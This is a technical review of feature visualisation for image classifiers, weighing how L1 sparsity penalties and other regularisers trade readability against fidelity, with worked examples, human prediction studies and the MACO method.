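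The study supports regularisation in general, but it does not show that sparsity helps. Its penalties were again the sixth-power norm and the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and changing C strengthened or weakened both together. Smoothness probably explains most of the preference. The task also differs from activation maximisation, because a whole layer's activations constrain the image far more than a single unit does. The penalties have more influence on the result with a single unit, so some regularisation is very probably still needed, though the best strength may differ.

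### A search through 300 settings

Yosinski and colleagues did synthesise images from scratch, and some of their settings made the images sparse, but only the researchers themselves judged the results. They generated 300 random combinations of L2 decay, blur and the two clipping operators described earlier, then looked at the results and chose four combinations that complemented each other.

| Setting | L2 decay per step | Blur width in pixels | Clipping by norm | Clipping by contribution |
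|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50th percentile | none |
| 2 | 0.3 | none | 20th percentile | none |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90th percentile |

They illustrated the differences with the "gorilla" output. Setting 1 tended to show a sparse set of important regions, setting 2 high-frequency patterns and setting 3 coarser patterns. They describe the group as ranging from densely detailed images to ones with "only sparse outlines of important regions".

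Yosinski and colleagues considered setting 3, the only one without clipping, the best single choice, and used it for most of their other class images and all their examples from the hidden layers. This is weak evidence against the idea that sparser images are always easier to read, because setting 3 also has the widest blur. They might have preferred the same blur combined with mild clipping. They published only four of the 300 combinations and did not rank the rest, so we can't separate the effects of blur and clipping.

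Some clipping, used on its own, made images easier to interpret, but too much made them harder. This fits the results for altered photographs, where L1.5 concentrated the changes on the object and L1 left too little of the object. In both cases the researchers preferred moderate sparsity to the most extreme.

### The problem of choosing by eye

When researchers choose a penalty because its images look clear, their expectations influence the result. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularisation a form of "pre-interpretation". The images that maximise a unit are often noise without regularisation, which makes them show the unit in terms of natural images that people already know how to read. Some of the meaning a viewer finds in the image may therefore come from the penalty. Offert adds that a unit may not correspond to any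 human concept, in which case a clear image would be misleading.

Offert's main example concerns a classifier for pornographic images. The images it scored as least pornographic showed hills and streams, probably because its training data included landscapes as harmless examples. This shows how people's choice of training data can influence a visualisation, but it is not evidence about penalties. The argument about regularisation is still plausible, since the Yosinski search selected settings in this way.

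*Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization* (Crook, 2021), an essay for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, compares the practice to exploratory data analysis. A researcher who tries many analyses and keeps the one with a significant result has not tested a hypothesis. In the same way, if researchers keep adjusting a method until its images look intelligible, those images can't show that the network has learnt intelligible features. Crook still considers such images a good way to find ideas that researchers can test separately.

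The choice of units can also bias viewers' impressions. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided hand-picking units with a clear meaning, and they found many of the patterns in the convolutional layers hard to name. In their 2016 comparison of methods, Nguyen and colleagues used classes for which earlier papers had published images, rather than choosing classes that favoured their own method. They still described the ranking as subjective and left readers to decide for themselves.

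One reply to Offert's criticism is to show several settings side by side. Yosinski and colleagues recommend this because viewing all four versions often gives a better idea of the unit than any one alone. Offert also recommends many images rather than one. A gorilla's face that appears both with and without clipping is unlikely to have been created by the clipping. But if the face stands alone on a blank background only in the clipped versions, the viewer should not conclude that the unit ignores the surroundings.

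This shows each penalty's influence but does not remove the selection, because the same people chose all four settings by eye from the same 300. Features common to all four could still reflect what those people expected to see. A stricter approach would be to choose the settings using one group of units, then apply them unchanged to another group and publish every result. Yosinski and colleagues did part of this by publishing an image, made with setting 3, for every channel in all five convolutional layers.

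## What a sparse image leaves out

Viewers can see whether an image is clear but not whether it represents what the unit responds to. This second property, fidelity, can mean at least three things: how high an activation the image reaches, whether it shows all the causes of that activation, and whether it resembles the real images that activate the unit. The first two can be checked with only the network and the synthesised image, while the third also requires photographs and a record of the unit's responses to them.

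Researchers do not use the word "faithful" consistently. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a set of images faithful if it activates the unit strongly, and treat closeness to natural images as a matter of interpretability.

### A unit with 101 pixels

Suppose a linear unit has a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0.1 on each of 100 others. Each pixel can range from −1 to 1, and the baseline is 0. Without a penalty, the search moves every pixel to 1, and the activation is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11.

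With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, moving a weak pixel to 1 would raise the activation by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.2, so all 100 weak pixels stay blank. The strong pixel raises the activation by 1 for the same penalty, so it goes to 1. The sparse image therefore has an activation of 1, about 9% of the full image's 11. It is still the best image for the penalised objective, since it scores 0.8 and the full image scores 11 − 20.2 = −9.2.

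The penalty affects weak pixels in the same way whether they form meaningless speckle or the texture of an animal's fur. Only the gradient of each pixel matters, and a texture that covers a large area can have a small gradient everywhere.

The possible loss grows with the size of the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the rule for a linear unit. If n weights have an average size of m, and every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, however many pixels there are. With 1,000 weak pixels instead of 100, the reachable activation would be 101, and the sparse image would reach only 1% of it.

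A squared L2 penalty also lowers the activation, but it keeps the weak pixels.

| Penalty | Strong pixel | Each weak pixel | Activation | Share from the weak pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Squared L2, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 71% |
| Squared L2, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |
| Squared L2, λ = 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 50% |

With λ = 1, the squared L2 image has the same activation as the sparse image, but half of that activation comes from pixels that the sparse image leaves blank. With λ = 5, the activation is much lower, yet the squared L2 image still contains every cause in proportion to its weight. Stretching the contrast would make its faint pixels visible again, but it cannot recover the pixels that are blank in the sparse image.

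### Textures, colours and scenes

Diffuse texture is the clearest example of something that activates a channel but that an L1 penalty may remove from the image. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel whose synthesised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges. The researchers then synthesised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

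None of this involved an L1 penalty, but one could make the first misreading more likely. If the eyes have a strong effect in a few pixels and the fur has a weak effect in many, the penalty would keep the eyes and remove the fur. A viewer would then see the eyes more clearly, even though the fur is the more important cause.

A sparsity penalty can remove broad areas of colour for the same reason. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green regions in some of their reconstructions from deep layers. Their penalties treat all colours equally, so they thought the green probably came from the network. In another network, whose early channels form two separate groups, reconstructions from one group showed mainly colour, while those from the other showed sharper edges and differences in brightness. A penalty strong enough to clear the background for an edge unit might blank most of the image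 for a colour unit.

An object's surroundings can also contribute to a unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the different kinds of image that activate a class output. They used the network's activations to group about 1,300 training photographs of the class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and started one search from each average. For "fishing reel", the results included reels on white, dark, ocean-blue and forest-green backgrounds, reels beside fish on grass, and people fishing at sea.

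These images suggest but do not prove that water or grass matters to the unit. Each search began from an average of photographs, so some of the background may remain from the starting image. Replacing the background with the baseline and measuring the change in activation would give better evidence.

### Causes hidden in the baseline colour

Some features remain in a sparse image but are invisible because they have the baseline colour, like a grey elephant on a mid-grey background. Research on attribution has documented the same problem with integrated gradients. This method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the pixel's average gradient along a path from the baseline image to the photograph, so a pixel with the baseline colour receives no importance.

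*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that the black parts of a killer whale receive no importance when the baseline is black. It also points out that a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but would receive no importance for a patient's risk if the baseline were zero. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because melanomas are often dark and would then receive almost no importance.

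*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Using the average training image as the baseline does not fully solve this, because that image may itself be highly atypical. In a synthesised image, a feature in the baseline colour still contributes to the activation, so the viewer cannot tell from the activation that they are missing one of its causes.

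### One image for several patterns

A unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a single image often shows only one of them. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers. The nine photographs that activated it most contained no flowers, but the synthesised images partly showed them. *Feature Visualization* describes another channel that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

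An L1 penalty can change which pattern appears. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two sums. Pattern A has 50 pixels of weight 0.3 and pattern B has 10 pixels of weight 1, with the same limits on pixel values as before. Without a penalty, the best image shows A, which gives an activation of 15, compared with 10 for B. With λ = 0.2, A scores 15 − 10 = 5 and B scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the best image shows the more compact pattern B, even though A activates the unit more. The unpenalised image is also incomplete, because it reaches the highest possible activation without showing B.

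Adding a term that rewards differences between images can reveal other causes of the same activation. The term compares how strongly pairs of channels respond together in each image, and lowers the total score when these patterns are similar. However, *Feature Visualization* notes that this term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, so a detail that appears in only one image is weak evidence of another cause.

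Zhou and colleagues give a statistical reason not to rely on a single image. They treat any penalty R as a prior with density proportional to exp(−λR(x)), just as an L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The penalised image is then the most probable single image given the activation as evidence.

The most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with pixel values that independently follow a bell curve around zero. The most probable image is blank, but random images almost always lie far from it. With 100 pixels, the chance that a random image lies within half the typical distance from the blank image is below one in a million. The same problem affects L1. The corresponding density is highest for the blank image, but images drawn from it have practically no pixels exactly at the baseline. The blank areas of a sparse image are thus a property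 of the optimum, and other images that are plausible under the same assumptions would not have them.

### How the loss varies between layers

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how a stronger smoothness penalty affects reconstruction error. They reconstructed 100 photographs from the activations of each layer, then repeated the experiment with the penalty 10 and 100 times as strong. The error is the distance between the recorded activations and those of the reconstruction, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs.

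| Layer | Weakest penalty | 10 times as strong | 100 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional layer | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The error rises by about 31 percentage points in the first layer but only 3 in the last. The later comparison of three strengths shows the same pattern.

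These numbers do not apply directly to an L1 penalty, because the experiment varied a penalty on squared differences between neighbouring pixels and kept the sixth-power norm fixed. Its images were also optimised to match whole layers rather than to activate a single unit. But it shows that the same penalty can be harmless for one layer and destructive for another, so a strength that works for class outputs needs a separate check before use on early channels.

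A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a good explanation. With a much weaker penalty, Mahendran and Vedaldi reproduced the activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. For the deepest layers, they accepted slightly larger errors to get images that were easier to interpret.

In 2016 they also tested whether the network gave the reconstruction the same class label as the original photograph. With a suitable strength for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. A similar test for a sparse image of a class would be whether that class still has the highest score. This test is lenient because an image could pass with 9% of the reachable activation if the other classes scored even lower.

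### Checking a penalised image

The simplest check is to plot the activation against λ, the strength of the L1 penalty. The starting noise, the number of steps and the smoothness terms should stay the same. The plotted activation should exclude the penalty and be measured on the image as displayed, in case the program used pixel values outside the visible range. For the 101-pixel unit, the activation stays at 11 until λ reaches 0.1, then drops to 1, and falls to zero once λ exceeds 1. The drop at 0.1 shows that a large group of weak pixels has disappeared together.

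The highest activation without a penalty may be a poor reference point, since it can be far above anything a photograph produces. Zhou and colleagues instead tuned each method they compared to reach about the same activation as the unit's four most activating photographs. If no photograph activated the 101-pixel unit above 2, a fall from 11 to 1 would be less serious than it seems.

A second image, synthesised from the same starting noise but without the L1 term, can show whether the blank pixels matter. Copying its values into the blank parts of the sparse image would raise the activation of the 101-pixel unit from 1 to 11. The pixels need to be restored together, because testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Restoring one weak pixel raises the activation only to 1.1, and removing one from the full image lowers it only from 11 to 10.9.

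The second image should keep the smoothness terms and jitter, because high-frequency patterns may dominate it without them. *SALVE* combines squared L2 and total variation, which is also a useful comparison. Matching the two images' activations makes it easier to see whether different causes produce the same result.

In a deep network, the effect of restoring pixels to the sparse image may depend on the rest of the image. The reverse test starts with the fuller image and sets the same pixels to the baseline. For a linear unit, both tests change the activation by the same amount. If the amounts differ for a deep network, the restored pixels interact with those that the penalty kept.

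In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found problems with evaluating attribution methods by either adding or removing pixels. The Insertion test adds important pixels to a baseline image, and the Deletion test replaces important pixels of a photograph with the baseline. 80% of the Insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, whereas most of the Deletion score came from more ordinary images. Restoring pixels to a sparse image resembles Insertion, so the result may partly reflect how the network responds to unusual images. The reverse test, which removes pixels from the fuller image, shares this problem because that image is also synthetic.

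The choice of baseline can change which pixel appears more important, even for a linear unit. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.05. Setting each to zero lowers the activation by 0.1 and 0.05 respectively, so the first appears more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the activation by 0.05 and 0.5 on average, so the second appears more important. Picard and colleagues prove that this difference changes which attribution methods are optimal.

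No tested baseline both removed information well and kept the image similar to the training data. For most of them, the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the baseline. It is therefore worth measuring the unit's activation for the baseline image alone and repeating the synthesis with a second baseline. Noise is another option for the removal test, but it needs several random draws because a noisy pixel can match the original by chance. A blurred copy changes smooth areas very little, so it can hide the importance of an even colour field.

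### Whether the lost activation is only noise

One objection is that the penalty may be working as intended when it removes most of the activation. If the 100 weak pixels contain only the kind of high-frequency pattern that often dominates unpenalised images, reducing the activation from 11 to 1 makes the image clearer and loses little useful information.

The size of the drop in activation doesn't show whether the penalty removed a real cause or only a fine pattern tied to exact pixel positions, but shifting both the sparse image and the fuller one by a few pixels can help. The test is to measure their activations again after the shift and compare the new difference with the original difference of 10. If the difference almost disappears, and does so for images from several random starts, the lost activation probably came from a fine pattern. If most of it remains and the restored areas repeatedly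 show the same texture or colour, the penalty probably removed a real cause. The test is less reliable for units that detect fine stripes or a feature at one exact position, because shifting the image also disrupts the real patterns these units detect.

Even a pattern that fails the test may matter to the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard datasets contain patterns that are highly predictive but fragile and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these noise-like patterns are useful. The dispute is about whether they help with classification, but a pattern can raise a unit's activation either way. Leaving the pattern out may be reasonable in an image meant for people, but the blank area is not evidence that the unit ignores it.

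## Whether the image matches the unit's response to real images

A synthesised image may help to predict how a unit responds to photographs. The main reason to expect this is the argument in *Feature Visualization* that synthesis isolates the causes of a unit's response. If a unit responds to birds but not to the branches they sit on, gradient ascent on its activation should not favour adding a branch.

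This argument weakens as regularisation gets stronger. *Feature Visualization* orders the known methods from no regularisation to the strongest. With none, the image is an adversarial pattern, made up only of things that cause the unit to respond but hardly occur in real life. Next come penalties on high frequencies, random transformations such as jitter, learned priors such as a generator trained on photographs, and finally a plain search through a collection of photographs. Stronger regularisation makes the image more realistic and more relevant to the network's ordinary use, but it may bring back the misleading correlations that weak regularisation avoids. For example, a generator that has learnt that birds sit on branches may draw a branch for a unit that ignores branches, and the viewer cannot tell whether the branch came from the unit or the generator.

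The article does not place norm penalties on this range. An L1 penalty probably belongs near the weak end, because its only information about photographs is a baseline colour. It will not add a branch that the unit ignores, but the pattern it keeps may never occur in a photograph.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. If an image synthesised for the "cat" output shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate similar neurons in the layers before the output. They used the class outputs of InceptionV1 because the correct answer for those units is known. They chose ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared these images with photographs that the network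 had classified correctly.

For each pair of images, they ranked all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's rank correlation). Even unrelated images agree to some extent, so they rescaled the result:

s = (r_synth − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_synth is the average correlation between synthesised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means a synthesised cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if r_synth were 0.35, r_same 0.5 and r_diff 0.3, the score would be 0.25.

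The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers. It rose only in the last third, where some increase is expected because the search had maximised the output itself. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthesised images score badly only because any unusual image would. They used two other collections of photographs, one of new pictures of the same classes and one of objects outside those classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same kind of object resembled one another much more than the synthesised images resembled their classes, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs therefore does not explain the low scores, although synthesised images may be far more unusual than either collection.

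Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurement supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because a rank correlation gives every activation in a layer the same weight, while a class output may depend mainly on a small share of them. The synthesised image could match the photographs on those activations and differ on the rest.

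An image can also score well on this check by including things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic synthesised picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. By the same reasoning, an image of only the grass might score lower, even though it would explain the unit better. A low score can therefore mean either that the image shows the wrong pattern or that it leaves out irrelevant surroundings, as a synthesised image should.

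This ambiguity would be worse for a sparse image. Photographs rarely contain large areas of flat grey, so a blank background would probably lower the similarity in many layers even if the remaining pattern were correct. Comparing only neurons whose receptive fields lie inside the pattern would reduce the problem. Geirhos and colleagues used the standard transformations in Lucent and list no L1 penalty among their settings, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a sparse image would have higher or lower similarity.

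### What a maximum reveals about other images

Geirhos and colleagues also proved several theorems about what a viewer can in principle infer from synthesised images. They assume an ideal case, in which the viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. The viewer must then predict the unit's activation for any other image. The theorems cover exact predictions, predictions within a fixed error, and the much easier task of saying whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

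A unit's most and least activating images don't determine how it responds to the images in between. Suppose two units each take a single grey pixel as input, with brightness from 0 to 1. Both units' activations rise from 0 at brightness 0 to 1 at brightness 1, but at brightness 0.5 unit A's activation is 0.1 and unit B's is 0.9. White is the most activating image for both units and black is the least, so a viewer who sees only those two images can't tell which unit is almost inactive at medium grey and which is almost fully active.

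A viewer who guesses the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activations is wrong by at most half the range. The main theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. This holds even if the viewer knows that the activation only rises or only falls with brightness, as it does for units A and B.

Even if a unit is known to be linear, its maximum and minimum activations and the images that produce them don't determine its response to other images when it has more than one input pixel. Suppose one unit has weights of 4 and 0.5, another has weights of 0.5 and 4, and each pixel ranges from −1 to 1. Both units reach their maximum of 4.5 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of −4.5 when both are −1. But when the first pixel is 1 and the second is −1, the first unit's activation is 3.5 and the second's is −3.5.

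Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make prediction reliable for linear units, but how much it helps depends on the norm. With a squared L2 penalty of strength λ = 4, the synthesised images are (0.5, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.5). These are scaled copies of the weights, so a viewer who knows λ can work out the response to every other image. With an L1 penalty of λ = 1, the images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The viewer can distinguish the two units but cannot recover their weights, since a unit with weights of 2 and 0.9 would also produce (1, 0). For a linear unit, the L1 image is therefore a better guide than an image with only pixel limits, but a worse one than the L2 image. The L2 penalty loses this advantage in deep networks, because the image matches the unit's gradient only at the image itself.

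To meet the theorems' standard, a guarantee must hold for every possible image, including noise that no camera would record, and for the worst unit that fits the evidence. A viewer may only want to know how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, and trained networks may contain few units as bad as the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such units, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also note that the same reasoning applies to a unit's most activating photographs. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that synthesised images are less informative than photographs.

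Someone can deliberately make a network's feature visualisations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues modified networks so that their units' visualisations show unrelated pictures, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while the networks classify photographs almost as accurately as before.

### Predicting a unit's response from examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images are useful in ordinary cases by asking people to predict how a channel of InceptionV1 would respond to new photographs. Participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that gave it very low activations on the other. These examples were either synthesised images or other photographs. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each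 extreme of the channel's activations, and participants chose the one they thought activated it more. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with such networks, on 45 channels. Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised examples and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other channels, the gap was larger, and experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating example instead of eighteen images, accuracy fell to 64% for a synthesised image and 73% for a photograph.

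Participants without examples performed close to chance, so these results show that synthesised images carry information about a unit. However, a simple search through photographs works better for this task. One objection is that the task favours photographs because the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how units behave on natural images. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict those responses. But a person could choose correctly by matching overall appearance, without knowing which feature causes the activation, and isolating the cause is the advantage that *Feature Visualization* attributes to synthesis.

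*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tests that advantage more directly. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. The study had five groups of 50 online participants, and each group saw a different kind of example.

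| Experiment | Synthesised examples | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, 10 experts | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Whole photographs, 23 participants | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Partly covered photographs, 50 participants per group | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthesised examples improved accuracy slightly compared with no examples, but they were no better than photographs. A mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images gave about the same accuracy, so combining the two did not help in this task. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63% accuracy without any examples.

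The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for synthesis, but it could have missed a small one. Each square covered about a sixth of the photograph, so it often could not separate an eye from the face around it. The study also tested only 18 channels. The same researchers repeated the earlier whole-photograph comparison, using 260 online participants, and again found photographs more informative than synthesised images.

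Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the whole-photograph task to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. They tested synthesised examples on seven of the networks, leaving out two transformers for which they found no convincing synthesis method. Photographs helped viewers more than synthesised images did on all seven. For two networks, they also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. Synthesised images may therefore help viewers predict a unit's response mainly to the few photographs that activate it most.

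A likely reason is that synthesised images lie far beyond that range. Borowski and colleagues found that theirs usually produced activations about ten times as high as the strongest photographs did. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports the same effect in a model that predicts brain activity. An image synthesised for the brain's face area raised the predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. According to the paper, this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

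Stopping the search early does not solve the problem. When Borowski and colleagues stopped it at the activation that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Recognisable patterns appeared only at activations higher than any photograph in their collection produced.

### How far these results apply to an L1 penalty

All three studies used the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, which combines Fourier storage with jitter, scaling and rotation. They added its diversity term when they needed several different images for one unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the term's strength for each unit. None reports an L1 or other penalty on the size of pixel values. Their results therefore apply to images whose high frequencies are controlled but whose backgrounds may still be busy.

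An L1 penalty might help viewers if their mistakes came from paying attention to weak background patterns, because it could leave the background blank. It might hurt them if their mistakes came from images that show only an extreme version of one cause of the unit's response, because it could remove other causes. No study appears to have repeated the prediction tasks with an L1 penalty as a condition.

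*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a later experiment in which 174 online participants did the task with partly covered photographs for class outputs of three networks, including a transformer. The visualisation method had a significant effect on how often they chose correctly. However, the experiment compared the recipe from *Feature Visualization* with a method that constrains image statistics, so it does not show what a pixel penalty would do.

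### Using the image to suggest a hypothesis

One reply to these criticisms is that researchers can use a synthesised image to form a hypothesis about the unit and then test it on real images, without treating the image as proof. *Feature Visualization* uses its images this way for the dog-fur channel, and states that feature visualisation on its own "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues also recommend the method for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise combining it with photographs and other methods.

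The reply is convincing as long as the test could fail. Suppose a sparse image shows two eyes on a blank background. A viewer might infer that the unit responds to eyes and that the surroundings don't matter. These claims need separate tests. To test the first, the researcher can measure the unit's activation for photographs with eyes, the same photographs with the eyes covered, and photographs of fur without eyes. To test the second, the researcher can paste the eyes into several other photographs. If the activation changes greatly from one photograph to another, the blank background was misleading.

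The photographs should also cover the unit's whole range of activations. A test that used only the photographs with the strongest activations could confirm that eyes matter for those but miss what causes weaker ones. Collections of photographs have a practical advantage here because they contain weak and moderate examples as well as strong ones.

Testing cannot correct every fault of the image, because if the penalty has removed the fur, the researcher may never think to test fur. But a synthesised image can also suggest causes that the top photographs do not contain, as it did with the flowers in Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel. Looking at both the synthesised image and the top photographs makes the researcher less likely to miss a cause.

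### Readable images and accurate ones

The experiments give some indirect evidence about whether a more readable image is also a more accurate guide to a unit's responses. Borowski and colleagues included nine channels that they or *Feature Visualization* had selected because their images were easy to interpret. Participants predicted these channels' responses slightly better than those of randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for synthesised examples). With only nine selected channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

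Participants' impressions were not a good guide either. In the first experiment, they rated how well synthesised images explained the photographs that activated a unit most strongly. The average rating was neither intuitive nor unintuitive, even though all three units came from the easily interpreted group. The same people then predicted responses correctly in 82% of trials. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, for almost all the networks, people who felt confident were more often right when they had seen photographs. With synthesised images, this held for at most two networks. A viewer who finds a synthesised image clear may therefore feel sure of an interpretation without being more likely to be right.

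The best evidence for a link comes from the robust ResNet50 in the same study. Researchers expect robust models to give more coherent images, and participants predicted the robust ResNet50's responses from synthesised images significantly better than they predicted the ordinary ResNet50's. But the two networks contain different units, and the robust model's may simply be easier to predict. For both networks, photographs still helped participants far more than synthesised images did.

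No one has shown that making an image more readable makes it more accurate, and no study has tested this directly for L1 penalties. A direct test would synthesise images for the same units with and without the penalty, then measure how easily people recognise each image and how well they can use it to predict the unit's response to photographs. Without such a test, the clarity of a sparse image is a reason to investigate the pattern it shows, but not evidence that the unit responds to that pattern in real images.

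## Methods that constrain image statistics instead of pixel size

Some parts of an image usually don't affect a unit's activation, but a synthesis method still has to fill them. An L1 penalty leaves them at the baseline colour, while several newer methods fill them with content typical of photographs. This usually makes the image easier to recognise, but a visible detail may then come from the method's prior (its built-in assumption about what images look like) rather than from the unit.

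### Fixed Fourier magnitudes

Each wave in an image's Fourier form has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the usual frequency scaling fails on large recent networks. When they applied it to every class of a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

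Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only for the phases φ that maximise

E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

Here r is the average magnitude of each wave in a large set of photographs, F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels, and τ is a random transformation. Fel and colleagues searched over the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The program computes r once, then runs 256 steps. In each step, it converts the waves to pixels, adds slight random noise, enlarges a random crop covering about a quarter of the image on average, passes the crop through the network, and changes the phases along the gradient.

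Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the overall size of the pixel values. By Parseval's theorem, an image with N pixels satisfies

Σᵢ xᵢ² = (1/N) Σ_ω r(ω)²

The right-hand side does not contain the phases, so every image that the search can reach has the same L2 norm, and a squared L2 penalty would only subtract a constant. The L1 norm can still vary. The four-pixel rows (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) have identical Fourier magnitudes and an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4, so an L1 term could favour the more concentrated image. However, an image has only about half as many free phases as pixels, so for most sets of magnitudes no choice of phases can set most of the pixels to zero.

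The search cannot weaken any wave, so for a unit that detects one small spot, the rest of the frame fills with structure the unit does not need, unless the waves cancel there. A unit that detects fine stripes has the opposite problem, because the stripes cannot be stronger than the average photograph allows. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

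The average Fourier magnitudes contain no shapes, so a recognisable shark in a MACO image depends on the phases, which the network's gradient sets. This is good evidence that the shark came from the network rather than the prior.

Fel and colleagues synthesised 500 class images for each of three networks, two of them transformers. They compared MACO with two baselines, the Fourier recipe from *Feature Visualization* and direct optimisation of pixels, each with ten kinds of transformation. For the standard vision transformer, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of the MACO images and 25% to 62% of the Fourier images. Images from all three methods were still far from photographs, with an FID of 242 for MACO, 258 for Fourier and 269 for pixels.

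In a test on one transformer, removing the crops and noise from MACO increased activation (the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7) but made the images less natural (FID worsened from about 208 to 325).

### An importance map instead of blank pixels

MACO deals with the leftover background separately. Computing the gradient for the phases requires first computing the gradient for the pixels. MACO saves these pixel gradients at every step and averages them into an importance map, then makes pixels with a small average gradient transparent in the displayed image.

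An L1 penalty clears the background during optimisation, so the network processes the same blank areas that the viewer sees. MACO's map hides the background only after optimisation has finished, so the activation comes from the full image, including the parts the map hides.

The map can therefore mislead much as an L1 penalty does. In the earlier unit with 101 pixels, the strong pixel has a gradient of 1 and each of the 100 weak ones has a gradient of 0.1. If opacity is proportional to the gradient, each weak pixel appears at a tenth of full opacity, although together they supply 91% of the activation when all pixels are at their limit. A viewer can still see the weak pixels by switching the map off, whereas an L1 penalty leaves them out of the image altogether.

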